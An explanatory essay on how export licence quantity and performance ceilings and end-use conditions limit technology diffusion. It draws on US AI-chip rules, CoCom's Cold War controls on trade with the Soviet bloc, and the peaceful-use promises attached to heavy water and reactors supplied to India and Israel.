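# Do licence ceilings and end-use conditions in export controls limit the spread of technology?

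## How export licences limit quantity, performance and use

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave its territory and who may receive them. The hard cases are mostly dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine tool that cuts car parts can also cut missile parts. A ban would end the trade in these items, and unrestricted export would leave the government no say in where they end up, so governments usually compromise by issuing export licences, which permit the sale of a stated item to a stated buyer. Licences often limit how much may be exported, how capable each item may be, or who may use it and for what. Governments have put such limits on trade with the Soviet bloc, nuclear supplies, encryption, supercomputers and, most recently, AI chips.

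### From control list to licence

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use exports. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a guide written for Congress, explain that the process starts with a control list that gives each item a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control, such as national security or nuclear nonproliferation. The exporter looks up the item and then the destination. BIS can also refuse a licence for an unlisted product bound for a military user or a weapons programme. Licence exceptions let exporters ship certain listed items without applying for a licence. One exception covers low-risk countries, but the foreign recipient must first sign a statement accepting the terms.

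Everyone else must apply for a licence. *Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations sets out how officials process applications. They examine the item, the stated use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence they hold. Within nine days they must act on the application or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and failure to reply counts as no objection. Disagreements go through a series of interagency committees and can reach the President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, not counting time spent checking the buyer or waiting for a foreign government's assurance. In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

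Whether a licence is granted depends a good deal on the review policy, which sets officials' starting position on an application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. Practice can also change greatly under similar rules. The annual report lists more than 2,100 licences that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List (foreign parties that face special licence requirements), against 16 between April and December 2025. BIS was using the report to advertise its own toughness, and the periods differ in length, but the gap is far too wide for these factors to explain.

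The obligations still apply after an item leaves the United States. A foreign buyer may need American permission to re-export it to another country, and so may the maker of a foreign product that contains enough controlled American content. Fergusson and colleagues note that criminal penalties can reach $1 million and 20 years in prison per violation. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that the civil maximum is now about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and that David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, called the law's financial penalties too low to deter.

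### Limits on amount and limits on capability

A licence ceiling is a limit, written into a licence or a rule, on how much may be exported or how capable the item may be. A quantity ceiling restricts the amount (kilograms, units, total computing power). Nearly every American licence for physical goods contains one, since *Part 750* requires both a quantity and a dollar value. The exporter may sometimes exceed the dollar value by up to 10 per cent, but never the quantity. Licences for software and technology carry no such figure, because a buyer can copy a program many times.

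This routine quantity ceiling restrains exports only weakly. It mostly reflects the quantity the exporter requested, generally lasts four years, and does not prevent the same buyer from being named in the next application. A cumulative cap closes that gap by limiting total exports to a buyer or country over a period.

A performance ceiling limits what each item can do, but not how many are sold. In the 1990s American companies could export mass-market encryption software fairly easily if its keys were no more than 40 bits long, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. An agency with enough computers could therefore break the encryption, however many copies the vendor sold. Governments can also limit performance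 and quantity together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers Nvidia's H200 AI chip, combines a performance ceiling on each chip with a cumulative cap on sales to China.

Which kind of ceiling constrains a buyer depends on whether many weak items can do the work of a few strong ones. Suppose a buyer acquires *n* items, each with capability *c*. A performance ceiling limits *c* and a unit quota limits *n*. Chips in a data centre can be combined to some extent, so a buyer held to a low *c* can compensate with a large *n*, and only a limit on the total *n* × *c* effectively constrains it. The total is irrelevant for encryption, because a million copies of a breakable program are still breakable.

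An annual quota limits the flow of exports, so the stock a buyer can build up depends on how long the machines last. If the quota is 10,000 machines a year and each lasts five years, the buyer's legal stock climbs to 50,000 and then levels off as new arrivals replace worn-out machines. If the machines last ten years, the same quota eventually permits 100,000. A cumulative cap of 30,000 with no expiry date keeps the stock from that supplier at or below 30,000, however long the machines last. Neither limit covers machines the buyer already owned, builds at home, buys elsewhere or smuggles in.

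Limits on what a buyer can use at any one time are rarer. BIS introduced one in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A chip's TPP is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The threshold is the same whether the chips arrived in one year or over five.

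### Conditions on use, from a promise to a lock

An end-use condition specifies who may use an exported item, for what purpose, where, or whether the buyer may pass it on. Diversion means moving the item to a user or place, or using it for a purpose, that the licence does not allow. Conditions against diversion are generally stronger the less they rely on the buyer's honesty.

The weakest limit is a written promise from the buyer, which is easy to give. American exporters may have to get the buyer to sign a statement of what will happen to the goods, on a form listed among the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS forms*. In 2023 a House committee complained that BIS was approving most requests to transfer controlled technology to Chinese companies, even though those companies would probably break their promises not to share it with the defence sector (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

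An end-user certificate is a more formal document that names the final user. The buyer's government often issues or countersigns it, which gives the exporting government someone to complain to. A stricter condition requires the buyer to get consent before reselling. The National Research Council described how this worked for items on the US munitions list, which then included strong encryption. The exporter had to write the restrictions into the sales contract. If the buyer broke them, the United States could prosecute, cut off future exports or press the buyer's government to act, and the exporter could sue. But fines are hard to collect from a firm with no American assets, and imprisonment may depend on an extradition treaty. The council called these remedies "cumbersome, uncertain, and slow", but said officials did use them.

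A post-shipment check adds a site visit to the paper controls described so far. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which looked at controls on Russia and Belarus, describes the process. A specialist in the United States uses shipping records, licences and intelligence to identify a suspicious shipment or buyer. An officer then visits the site, tries to find the item and asks how it is being used. The result is favourable, unfavourable (there are signs of diversion or another violation) or unverified (for example, the door is locked or nobody can locate the company). BIS completed 1,786 post-shipment checks worldwide in fiscal year 2025.

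Continuous inspection is meant to track an item between visits, since a visit shows only where the item was that day. The main example is nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency audits a plant's accounts of its nuclear material, inspects the plant repeatedly, and uses seals and cameras to monitor it between inspections.

A technical lock builds the restriction into the product. The 40-bit encryption exports required a simple lock that kept the user from altering the encryption mechanism, and the State Department made vendors encrypt test data to prove that the software worked as they had described. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, regard a more ambitious lock, software that runs only for authorised users, as possible but still speculative. A lock is the strongest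 condition only if it holds, and breaking one in private may leave less trace than turning an inspector away.

### What spreads, and what a limit is for

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to people who did not have it before. It takes at least four forms, and a limit can stop one without stopping the others. A buyer can possess the item. A user can have access to it without possessing it, for instance by renting computing power over a network. A country can acquire the ability to make it. People can also learn how it works, though understanding a jet engine, for example, is far from being able to build one.

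Quantity ceilings limit possession, but access needs separate rules. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented its November 2026 measure as a way to bring controls on remote use into line with those on physical shipment. The ability to make things depends on equipment and engineers' practical know-how, so American controls also cover technical help. Under the "deemed export" rule, telling a foreign national in the United States about a controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's country. Knowledge is harder to hold back than possession, access or the ability to make things. For example, by 1996 both of the encryption algorithms that American vendors used in their 40-bit exports had appeared on the internet.

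Governments also set limits for different reasons. Some limits are meant to deny the other side a capability permanently, and others to delay it. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, a 2023 essay by John Krige and Mario Daniels in Issues in Science and Technology, says that from the 1970s the main goal of American controls was to stay at least one technological generation ahead, which assumes that the other side will keep advancing. Some limits try to steer buyers towards approved uses, as suppliers did when they sold heavy water for peaceful reactors. Others are meant to gather information. The National Research Council found that encryption controls served to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give the government a detailed view of new products, because vendors had to describe them to get a licence.

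A limit can meet one of these aims and miss another. One that holds a rival back by five years has delayed the rival without denying it the technology. A limit meant to gather information can succeed even if officials approve every application. Gallagher and colleagues reviewed efforts since the Cold War to keep dual-use capabilities from determined buyers. They concluded that these efforts had slowed the buyers but rarely stopped them, and had pushed some into developing their own technology. Whether that counts as success depends on what the governments wanted.

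### How to tell whether a limit worked

A fair test of an export limit considers its makers' stated aim, what happened, and what would probably have happened without the limit. People tend to skip the last. Suppose a licence allows 100 machines and the buyer takes all 100 from the licensed supplier. If the buyer wanted 500 and could not get the rest elsewhere, the ceiling reduced the purchase by 400. If the buyer only wanted 100, the ceiling made no difference. If the buyer wanted 500 and bought the other 400 from another supplier, the ceiling mainly moved sales to a competitor.

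Specialists call that last possibility foreign availability, meaning the supply of a comparable item from sources outside the control. American regulations recognise it where the foreign item is of comparable quality, the target country can get it, and there is enough of it to make the control ineffective. Foreign availability can change over time, partly because the control gives buyers who cannot import the item a reason to build it themselves.

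Governments try to reduce foreign availability by acting together. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries, operated from 1949 to 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is larger and looser. Its members, now 42 governments including Russia, share control lists for arms and dual-use goods but cannot block one another's sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, sets common guidelines for exports of nuclear and related dual-use items.

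Even when a control's aim is clear and foreign supply is fairly well understood, two gaps in the evidence remain. One is undetected diversion. In fiscal year 2024 BIS selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment check, about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The 1,786,369 figure covers all exports, most of which presumably needed no licence, so the share of sensitive goods checked must be higher. Of the 642 checks selected over five years, 23 never took place.

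The results of completed checks are also hard to interpret. The audit of Russia and Belarus controls lists 676 checks over two years, of which 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Between 6 and 20 per cent of the cases therefore involved a violation, depending on how many of the unverified ones did. This range is not a usable estimate of diversion across exports in general, because the cases were not a random sample. Specialists picked them because they looked risky, which should push the rate up, but they picked them inconsistently. One searched shipments from the past year, another went back five years, and none had carried out a risk assessment.

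Official figures can also understate how much trade a control prevents, because exporters who expect a refusal may not apply for a licence. A BIS forecast gives a rough idea of how many applications are missing. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it predicted 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. That is about a third of one per cent of its annual caseload, though a single application can cover a very large number of chips.

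## Quotas and civilian-use conditions in Cold War trade with the Soviet bloc

From 1950 to 1958, CoCom limited how much of certain goods its members could sell to the Soviet bloc. It then dropped these quotas, and in the 1970s members argued mostly about exceptions, such as whether a particular embargoed computer could go to a particular institute for civilian work.

### The list of goods sold in limited amounts

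CoCom sorted dual-use goods into three lists. Members agreed not to sell List I goods to the bloc. They could sell List II goods up to an agreed quantity, and List III goods freely as long as they monitored the trade. Munitions and nuclear items were on separate lists and fully embargoed. A 1951 policy paper of the US National Security Council describes List II as goods of secondary strategic importance, plus some that Washington considered of primary importance. The allies had presumably refused to ban the latter. A quota was therefore partly a compromise between governments, and it is poor evidence of how much of a good anyone thought it was safe for the Soviet Union to have.

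Copper went through all three levels of control in four years. CoCom put it under quota in August 1950 and under embargo in April 1951. In 1954 it moved bare copper wire to List III but kept the other primary forms of the metal under embargo. Soviet buyers could then import unlimited copper as wire, though they still could not import ingots.

DeLany (1955) explained to Congress in *East-West Trade Controls* that members refused further licences for a List II good once the agreed quantity had gone to the bloc. DeLany was a deputy director at the agency whose head administered the Battle Act, which tied American aid to cooperation on export controls. The limit worked like a cumulative cap because it applied to total shipments rather than to a single licence. CoCom could express it as a value or as a number of units, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by Congress's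 Office of Technology Assessment. A limit on units gives buyers a reason to order the largest model available, while under a limit on value they can order fewer machines as prices rise.

Officials also sometimes treated quantity as a clue to purpose. According to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British archives, British officials in 1950 saw little objection to sending Eastern Europe 500 grams of thorium nitrate for chemical analysis but expected to refuse 500 kilograms. The Americans opposed even the smallest shipment.

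Members had to divide each quota as well as set its size. In 1957 they were working out quotas for China, which had until then faced a stricter embargo than the Soviet Union. David Eccles, the British trade minister, told Parliament that some quotas would probably operate globally and that members would divide the rest between countries, with some room for adjustment (Hansard, 1957). Under a global quota, presumably one total open to every member, exporters have a reason to sell quickly before it runs out, and each government needs to know what the others have shipped. Fixed national shares remove that pressure but can leave one country's share unused while exporters in another turn buyers away.

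Goods under quota had less protection against diversion than embargoed goods did. One CoCom procedure, which covered the quota goods on List II, required the importing country to verify that goods had arrived and come under its own export controls. A second procedure, which kept goods from passing through a member country to the bloc without the original exporter's permission, applied only to embargoed items. *The Consultative Group* (1955), a staff study for the US Council on Foreign Economic Policy (CFEP), describes both procedures.

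### Why CoCom gave up quotas

In August 1954 CoCom cut the embargo list from about 250 items to 170 and the quota list proportionally much further, from about 90 to 20, according to Hansard (1954). The CFEP study gives several reasons. Members now expected a long period of tension short of war, had growing surpluses to sell, and thought they could enforce a shorter list better. The United States was also losing leverage. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was $6.3 billion, and Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was $1.8 billion. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to about $2.5 billion.

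The British wanted to loosen the controls further. Before the 1958 review, Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd told Washington that the Soviet Union was already a powerful industrial state and that anything like an economic blockade was out of date. In July 1958 CoCom cut the embargo list from 181 items to 118 and lifted all quantity limits, according to Time's *Cutting the List*. The Office of Technology Assessment still described a quantity list in 1979, so the list may have survived on paper or returned in some form. By then, however, most of the troublesome dual-use items were on the embargo list.

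It is hard to establish whether the quotas reduced Soviet purchases, partly because CoCom worked in secret and partly because the bloc bought little anyway. DeLany calculated that the communist countries' share of the free world's trade had fallen from 7.2 per cent in 1938 to 3.5 per cent in 1948, before the controls took effect, and to 2.3 per cent by 1955. He blamed a Soviet policy of self-sufficiency and a shortage of goods to offer in exchange. This argument suited him, since he was answering the charge that controls had severely reduced trade. But if he was right, some quotas may have exceeded what the bloc would have bought without them.

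The controls clearly restricted the supply of some scarce goods. One American official told the National Security Council that Soviet buyers had paid five times the original price to get them through clandestine trade. This is evidence that the controls made the goods more expensive but did not stop Soviet buyers from getting them. An American policy finding from the mid-1950s, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, was that even the strongest trade controls would only slightly reduce the communist countries' economic capacity for war, but that the reduction was worth having.

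### Computers by exception

A CoCom member that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception. Its government put the case to a weekly meeting in Paris, where every other member had to agree. Officials considered the item's technical specifications, its user, its stated purpose and whether the buyer could get it outside CoCom. The value of approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and most of the trade was in computers. Approved computer sales rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977, excluding a few very large deals that never went ahead.

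In 1976 CoCom members approved 884 of 1,057 requests and rejected only 36, but the approved requests accounted for $162 million of the $446 million requested. Exporters withdrew requests worth another $187 million, and $73 million was still pending. The approved requests were evidently much smaller on average than those withdrawn or still pending. The United States caused most of the outright refusals (30 of the 31 in 1977), but it also submitted about two-fifths of that year's requests because its companies led the world in computers.

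Britain and the United States had a separate understanding that amounted to a performance ceiling. Britain could sell the bloc any computer below the top of the range but could not pass on the knowledge needed to design or build computers. In turn, the United States would not block American components from reaching British manufacturers. *Swimming with the coelacanth* records that the two governments interpreted these terms very differently.

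Differences like this let Soviet buyers turn to other suppliers. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence for a computer for Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract eventually went to a French firm. The refusal lost Sperry-Univac the sale and probably delayed Tass in getting a computer.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States generally refused to agree to exceptions for it, and kept this policy for most of the 1980s. Tech Monitor reported that CoCom cleared many minicomputers and workstations for sale only in 1991, when it halved its list of controlled civilian technologies.

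### The ICL computers at Serpukhov

International Computers Limited (ICL), which the British government regarded as a national champion, wanted to sell two 1906A computers to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, south of Moscow. The institute had the world's most powerful particle accelerator at the time and already used a Soviet BESM-6 computer and an IBM machine that CoCom had authorised. In 1970 the United States vetoed the sale on the grounds that the ICL machines contained American components.

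Prime Minister Edward Heath appealed personally to President Nixon, reminding him of a remark that such a sale mattered far more to Britain's economy than to America's. Nixon gave way about two months later. In July 1971 Heath told Parliament that the deal was worth over £5 million and that the contract would contain conditions to ensure "that the computers will be used solely for peaceful purposes" (Hansard, 1971). In return, the Americans had also required Britain to support tight controls on computers and computer technology in the coming review of CoCom's lists.

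A seller could police such a promise with visits, usage records and limits on spare parts, each of which provides different information. A visit can confirm that the computer is still there. This check is fairly reliable for a large mainframe, which is hard to move and needs skilled maintenance. If the supplier's engineers maintain the machine, they can see it often without arranging a formal inspection.

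Usage records can show how many hours the computer ran and for whom. An inspector could compare them with the work the accelerator should have generated and ask about any large surplus. But the institute's staff would have written the records, and a job's title does not prove its purpose. Designing particle detectors and designing nuclear weapons both require calculating how particles travel through matter. To tell these calculations apart, an inspector would need the program, its input data and enough expertise to understand both.

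Limits on spare parts make it harder for the buyer to assemble a second machine or stockpile parts in case the supplier leaves. They also let the supplier withhold parts if the buyer refuses an inspection visit. Both effects matter less to a buyer who can make the parts or get them elsewhere. The limits do not help an inspector find out what the machine is used for.

Even if the institute kept its promise, two British computers doing civilian physics could free a Soviet computer for military work. No inspection at Serpukhov could detect this, because the military work would happen elsewhere, on a machine the West had not supplied. The condition could therefore have kept the ICL computers on peaceful work without denying the Soviet military any computing power. How much of that power it denied depends on whether the Soviet government would otherwise have given the institute more of its own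 scarce machines.

### The Kama River truck plant

The Serpukhov condition covered what the buyer did with the computers, whereas the dispute over the Kama River plant was about whether a condition on a factory's equipment also covered the factory's products. The Soviet Union built the plant on the Kama, east of Moscow, in the 1970s to produce 150,000 heavy trucks a year. American companies supplied foundry equipment, machine tools and a computer under licences for civilian truck production, and West European companies supplied much of the rest.

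In 1979 Lawrence Brady, a senior licensing official at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the Soviet military was using the Kama plant's trucks and engines. Brady and other critics considered this diversion. His superiors replied that the licences did not forbid sales of the trucks to the military, so the Soviet side had not broken any condition. Soviet forces then used Kama trucks in the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Carter administration cut off further American equipment for the plant.

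The department had the stronger reading of the licences, since the equipment was installed to make general-purpose trucks and was doing so. But the condition was narrow. A post-shipment check could confirm that the machine tools were in the factory but not control who received the trucks. Enforcing a condition on customers would have meant tracking tens of thousands of trucks a year in a country where the state owned the factory and ran the army.

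It is also unclear how much a refusal would have achieved. CoCom had lifted its controls on all kinds of trucks in 1958, so the Soviet Union could have imported them from Western Europe, though it would have had to spend foreign currency on them every year. The plant let it make them at home. The distinction between buying products and being able to make them became central to American policy in the 1970s. In 1976 the Bucy report, prepared for the Defense Department under a Texas Instruments executive, argued that controls should concentrate less on finished products and more on the know-how to design and manufacture them.

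### Smuggling, copying and the remaining gap

The Soviet Union also obtained Western technology through front companies, which bought computers legally in the West and then smuggled them east, as Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions* describes. Enforcement varied between members. National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* found that when it was unclear whether an item was controlled, American firms tended to refuse the order or apply for permission, while foreign firms were more likely to ship it.

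In the best-known violation of CoCom rules, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment for making submarine propellers in the early 1980s. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the paperwork falsely described the Norwegian items as spare parts for a civilian facility and the Japanese machines as older, uncontrolled models. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site until 1984. American analysts discovered the new, quieter propellers in 1987. Licensing failed as much as inspection did, because officials had accepted false descriptions of the goods before they were shipped.

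Soviet industry could spread a design much further by copying it than by importing machines. In 1969 ICL's chairman hoped to persuade Soviet planners to base their new family of commercial computers on an ICL design. The planners chose IBM's System/360 instead. Soviet-bloc factories began producing compatible machines in about 1972, roughly seven years after IBM's first deliveries. Copying gave them access to a large body of existing software but committed them to following IBM, which had already moved on to its next generation of computers.

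Estimates of how much the controls widened the technology gap are rough, and some come from people with an interest in the answer. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for present controls on China. Soon afterwards the CIA disclosed that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Philip Hanson, whose history of Soviet technology acquisition the study treats as authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

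### A porous barrier or a costly delay

British officials often doubted that CoCom was worth the trouble. Christopher Ewart-Biggs, a diplomat at the Paris embassy, observed that the Soviet Union could already do Britain fatal damage, and that CoCom was only making this "marginally more expensive". American officials thought the embargo was worthwhile. They argued that Soviet industry could not mass-produce reliable equipment, so the embargo forced it to build advanced computers at great cost, and that relaxing the controls would help the Soviet Union make up a military shortfall. Both sides accepted that the embargo raised Soviet costs but disagreed about whether the increase was large enough to matter.

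*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy was perhaps the most important cause of the gap, because the Soviet Union obtained key technologies but could not absorb them, spread them through industry or turn them into good products. Galeev and Sastry give an example from Soviet archives, in which a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Ministries also asked several intelligence agencies to acquire identical machines. Galeev and Sastry nevertheless judge that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", which fits poorly with their own evidence of smuggling and Soviet waste.

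Nobody has established how much of the gap came from the embargo and how much from Soviet inefficiency, and a precise division may not be possible because each affected the other. An efficient Soviet computer industry would have lost much less from an embargo, since it could have built substitutes. The embargo also made imported machines scarcer, which gave Soviet agencies more reason to compete for them and hoard what they got. Free trade would have eased the shortage, but it would not have given factory managers a reason to use the machines well. The most defensible estimate is therefore that the controls delayed the Soviet Union by some years in particular fields, chiefly electronics, and that it would have lagged behind even without them.

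## Reactors and heavy water sold on a promise of peaceful use

Nuclear suppliers in the 1950s also relied on civilian-use conditions, but they dealt with friendly governments and had few competitors. Canada gave India a reactor, the United States sold India the heavy water to run it, and Norway sold heavy water to Israel, each on a promise of peaceful use. India later used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in a nuclear explosion. Israel used the Norwegian heavy water in the reactor that, by most outside accounts, made the plutonium for its unacknowledged weapons.

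Heavy water lets a country run a reactor on natural uranium, without enriching it. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Each split releases fast neutrons, which are much more likely to split other uranium-235 nuclei if something slows them down. Ordinary water slows neutrons but absorbs too many to keep a chain reaction going in natural uranium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, absorbs far fewer. The uranium-238 that makes up nearly all the rest of the fuel captures some neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate chemically from the spent fuel. Fuel removed from the reactor early yields the plutonium best suited to weapons. About 6 kilograms of plutonium was enough for the Nagasaki bomb. The reactor does not use up the heavy water, so one delivery can last for decades.

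### The Canadian reactor and the American water

On 28 April 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor as aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development programme. According to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing, manufacturing and installing it, while India provided the site, labour and local materials. In the agreement, as quoted by Abraham and Ramana, India promised to ensure that "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" would be "employed for peaceful purposes only".

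The US Atomic Energy Commission authorised the sale of 10 tons of heavy water to India and then approved another 11, after finding that the sale served American national security. Under the contract, quoted in a US State Department cable (1970), India could use the water only for work related to "the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes" or research into it, and could not resell it. Some American documents date the contract to March 1956 and others to March 1960.

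Canada's promise was the broader of the two because it covered the reactor's products, which plainly included plutonium. The American contract mentioned only the water, so the US government had to argue that making plutonium for an explosive was a forbidden use of it. Neither promise came with international inspection.

Canada had a chance to add inspection in 1960, when it agreed to supply up to 100 fuel elements. The US State Department's *Safeguards* (1960), a record of talks with a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, describes the resulting secret letter. India would keep its own records, inspect itself and audit the fuel once a year, and Canada could ask for a joint audit. The audit covered only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although, according to the letter, nobody could tell this apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel. An American official told Williamson that Canada in effect had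 no safeguards, and Williamson privately agreed that the terms were weak. He explained that the 1956 agreement predated any emphasis on safeguards, and that India might otherwise have finished the reactor alone with Indian fuel. Canada feared that the reactor would then fail and damage Canadian prestige.

### Warnings before the test

American officials saw signs of a weapons option ten years before India's test. In 1964 the State Department's intelligence bureau considered a report that India was changing the reactor's fuel every six months, which was unusually often for research but ideal for producing weapons-grade plutonium. According to a Wilson Center summary, the bureau concluded that India had taken a first deliberate step towards having such plutonium available on demand.

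Canadian inspectors who visited the reactor, by then known as CIRUS, in June 1968 also found lightly irradiated fuel. They thought India could make up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to declassified telegrams reported in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). The fuel gave the inspectors reason for suspicion, but it was not a breach because India had not promised to leave fuel in the reactor for any minimum time.

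In 1970 the United States decided to tell India how it interpreted the heavy water contract. The US State Department's *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970), a cable to the embassy in New Delhi, explained that India might otherwise use the plutonium in a "peaceful" explosive and then blame the United States for staying silent. On 16 November American officials gave the Indian Atomic Energy Commission a written statement that this use would violate the contract. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

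By 1972 American officials had also identified CIRUS as the probable source of the plutonium, because India's other American-assisted reactors were under inspection. They gave this reasoning in a legal note attached to *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972), a briefing for the deputy secretary of state. The note also set out India's likely defence, that explosives for digging canals or reservoirs were a civil use.

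The timing was harder to predict. In March 1972 the Canadian government saw no evidence that India planned a test and thought India was "leaving their options open", according to the US State Department's *Indian Nuclear Intentions* (1972). Some officials at Canada's nuclear regulator thought India could build a device within a year. They also noted that statistics on Indian plutonium production had stopped arriving about 18 months earlier, according to a Wilson Center summary of the cables.

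A more precise forecast would not have given Washington much more leverage. The US State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156* judged American influence over India's decision "marginal" and warned that a conspicuous effort could hasten a test. According to Sisco's legal note, the only significant leverage in the nuclear agreements was the option to stop supplying enriched uranium to the American-built power reactors at Tarapur. India could have retaliated by refusing to pay the $88 million it owed for the plant and its first fuel.

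### The 1974 explosion and the meaning of "peaceful"

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. According to Abraham and Ramana, one reason for the label was that the plutonium came from CIRUS, a reactor India had promised to use only for peaceful purposes.

The wording of both agreements gave India's reading some support. They restricted the purpose for which India could use what it received, but neither clause mentioned explosives. The idea of a civil nuclear explosion also did not originate in India. The 1972 American study had suggested offering India "peaceful nuclear explosion services", which Sisco called unpromising because India was unlikely to accept.

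The United States argued that nobody can distinguish the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive from that of a weapon, so developing one amounts to developing the other. It cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring any "nuclear explosive devices". However, India had refused to join the treaty, which came 12 years after the original promises. Schneider (1974) acknowledged in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable written on the day of the test, that India did not accept the American interpretation. He had also reviewed India's public statements on its nuclear policy and found "no dissimulation" in them.

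Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India because of the test. The United States was slower to confront India. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (August 1974) cited a compelling political need to raise CIRUS with India, but proposed waiting until talks about Tarapur had finished. The State Department later argued that India had mixed the American heavy water with its own, so nobody could conclusively establish the plutonium's origin.

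Gary Milhollin disputed this in *Stopping the Indian Bomb* (1987). He directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a group that campaigned for stricter controls on nuclear exports. Milhollin pointed out that the only heavy water in CIRUS when it started was American. A reactor of this type loses about 0.3 per cent of its heavy water a year, so at least 95 per cent of the American water should still have been there in 1974 unless India had deliberately removed it.

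India had an arguable case on the wording alone, especially against the American contract. But the Americans were right about the consequences, since a country that can set off a "peaceful" device can build a bomb. If the suppliers wanted to keep their exports from helping India build one, the condition failed, largely because it restricted India's purpose, which India could describe for itself, when the suppliers' real concern was what India would be able to make.

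### Norway's sale to Israel

Unlike Canada, Norway secured a right to inspect when it secretly agreed to sell heavy water to Israel. Olaf Solli of the Norwegian foreign ministry told an American official about the agreement in June 1959. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Memorandum of Conversation with Norwegian Foreign Ministry* (1959) records that Norway could inspect, could end the deal if Israel broke the terms, and might later hand inspection to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

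The sale bypassed Norwegian export licensing. The Norwegian firm Noratom bought back 20 tons of heavy water it had sold to Britain and shipped it from there to Israel. Solli explained that a Norwegian export licence would have caused political difficulty and threatened a Norwegian fertiliser plant's business in Egypt. British civil servants handled their side without telling ministers and asked for no peaceful-use condition of their own. The Washington Times (2005) reported that one of them thought it would be "somewhat overzealous" to insist on safeguards.

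Norway last inspected the heavy water in 1961, two years before Israel started its Dimona reactor, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A Heavy Water Whitewash*. Norway therefore never checked the water when it could have helped to make plutonium. American specialists visited Dimona every year from 1965 to 1969, but in 1968 the CIA told President Johnson that Israel had already made a bomb.

Norway had not used its inspection right when Milhollin's group publicised it in November 1986. Milhollin also wrote the fullest account of what followed, the Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*. Norway's foreign ministry first replied that, as far as it knew, Israel was using the water peacefully. Under pressure from the press and parliament, Norway then asked for an IAEA inspection. Israel refused, saying that it could not tell Norwegian water from its other stocks and that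 the agency was biased.

In 1988 Israel offered to show Norwegian officials about nine tons of heavy water, which it said was all that remained of 21 tons (Norway had shipped one more in 1970). The officials would see the water away from Dimona, with no access to plutonium and no guarantee that the water was Norwegian. Norwegian diplomats accepted, but opposition in parliament blocked the deal. Norway announced that year that it would stop exporting heavy water. In April 1990 Israel agreed to sell back 10.5 tons, again saying this was all that remained. Norway's right to inspect ended with the buy-back, which The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway* dates to 1991.

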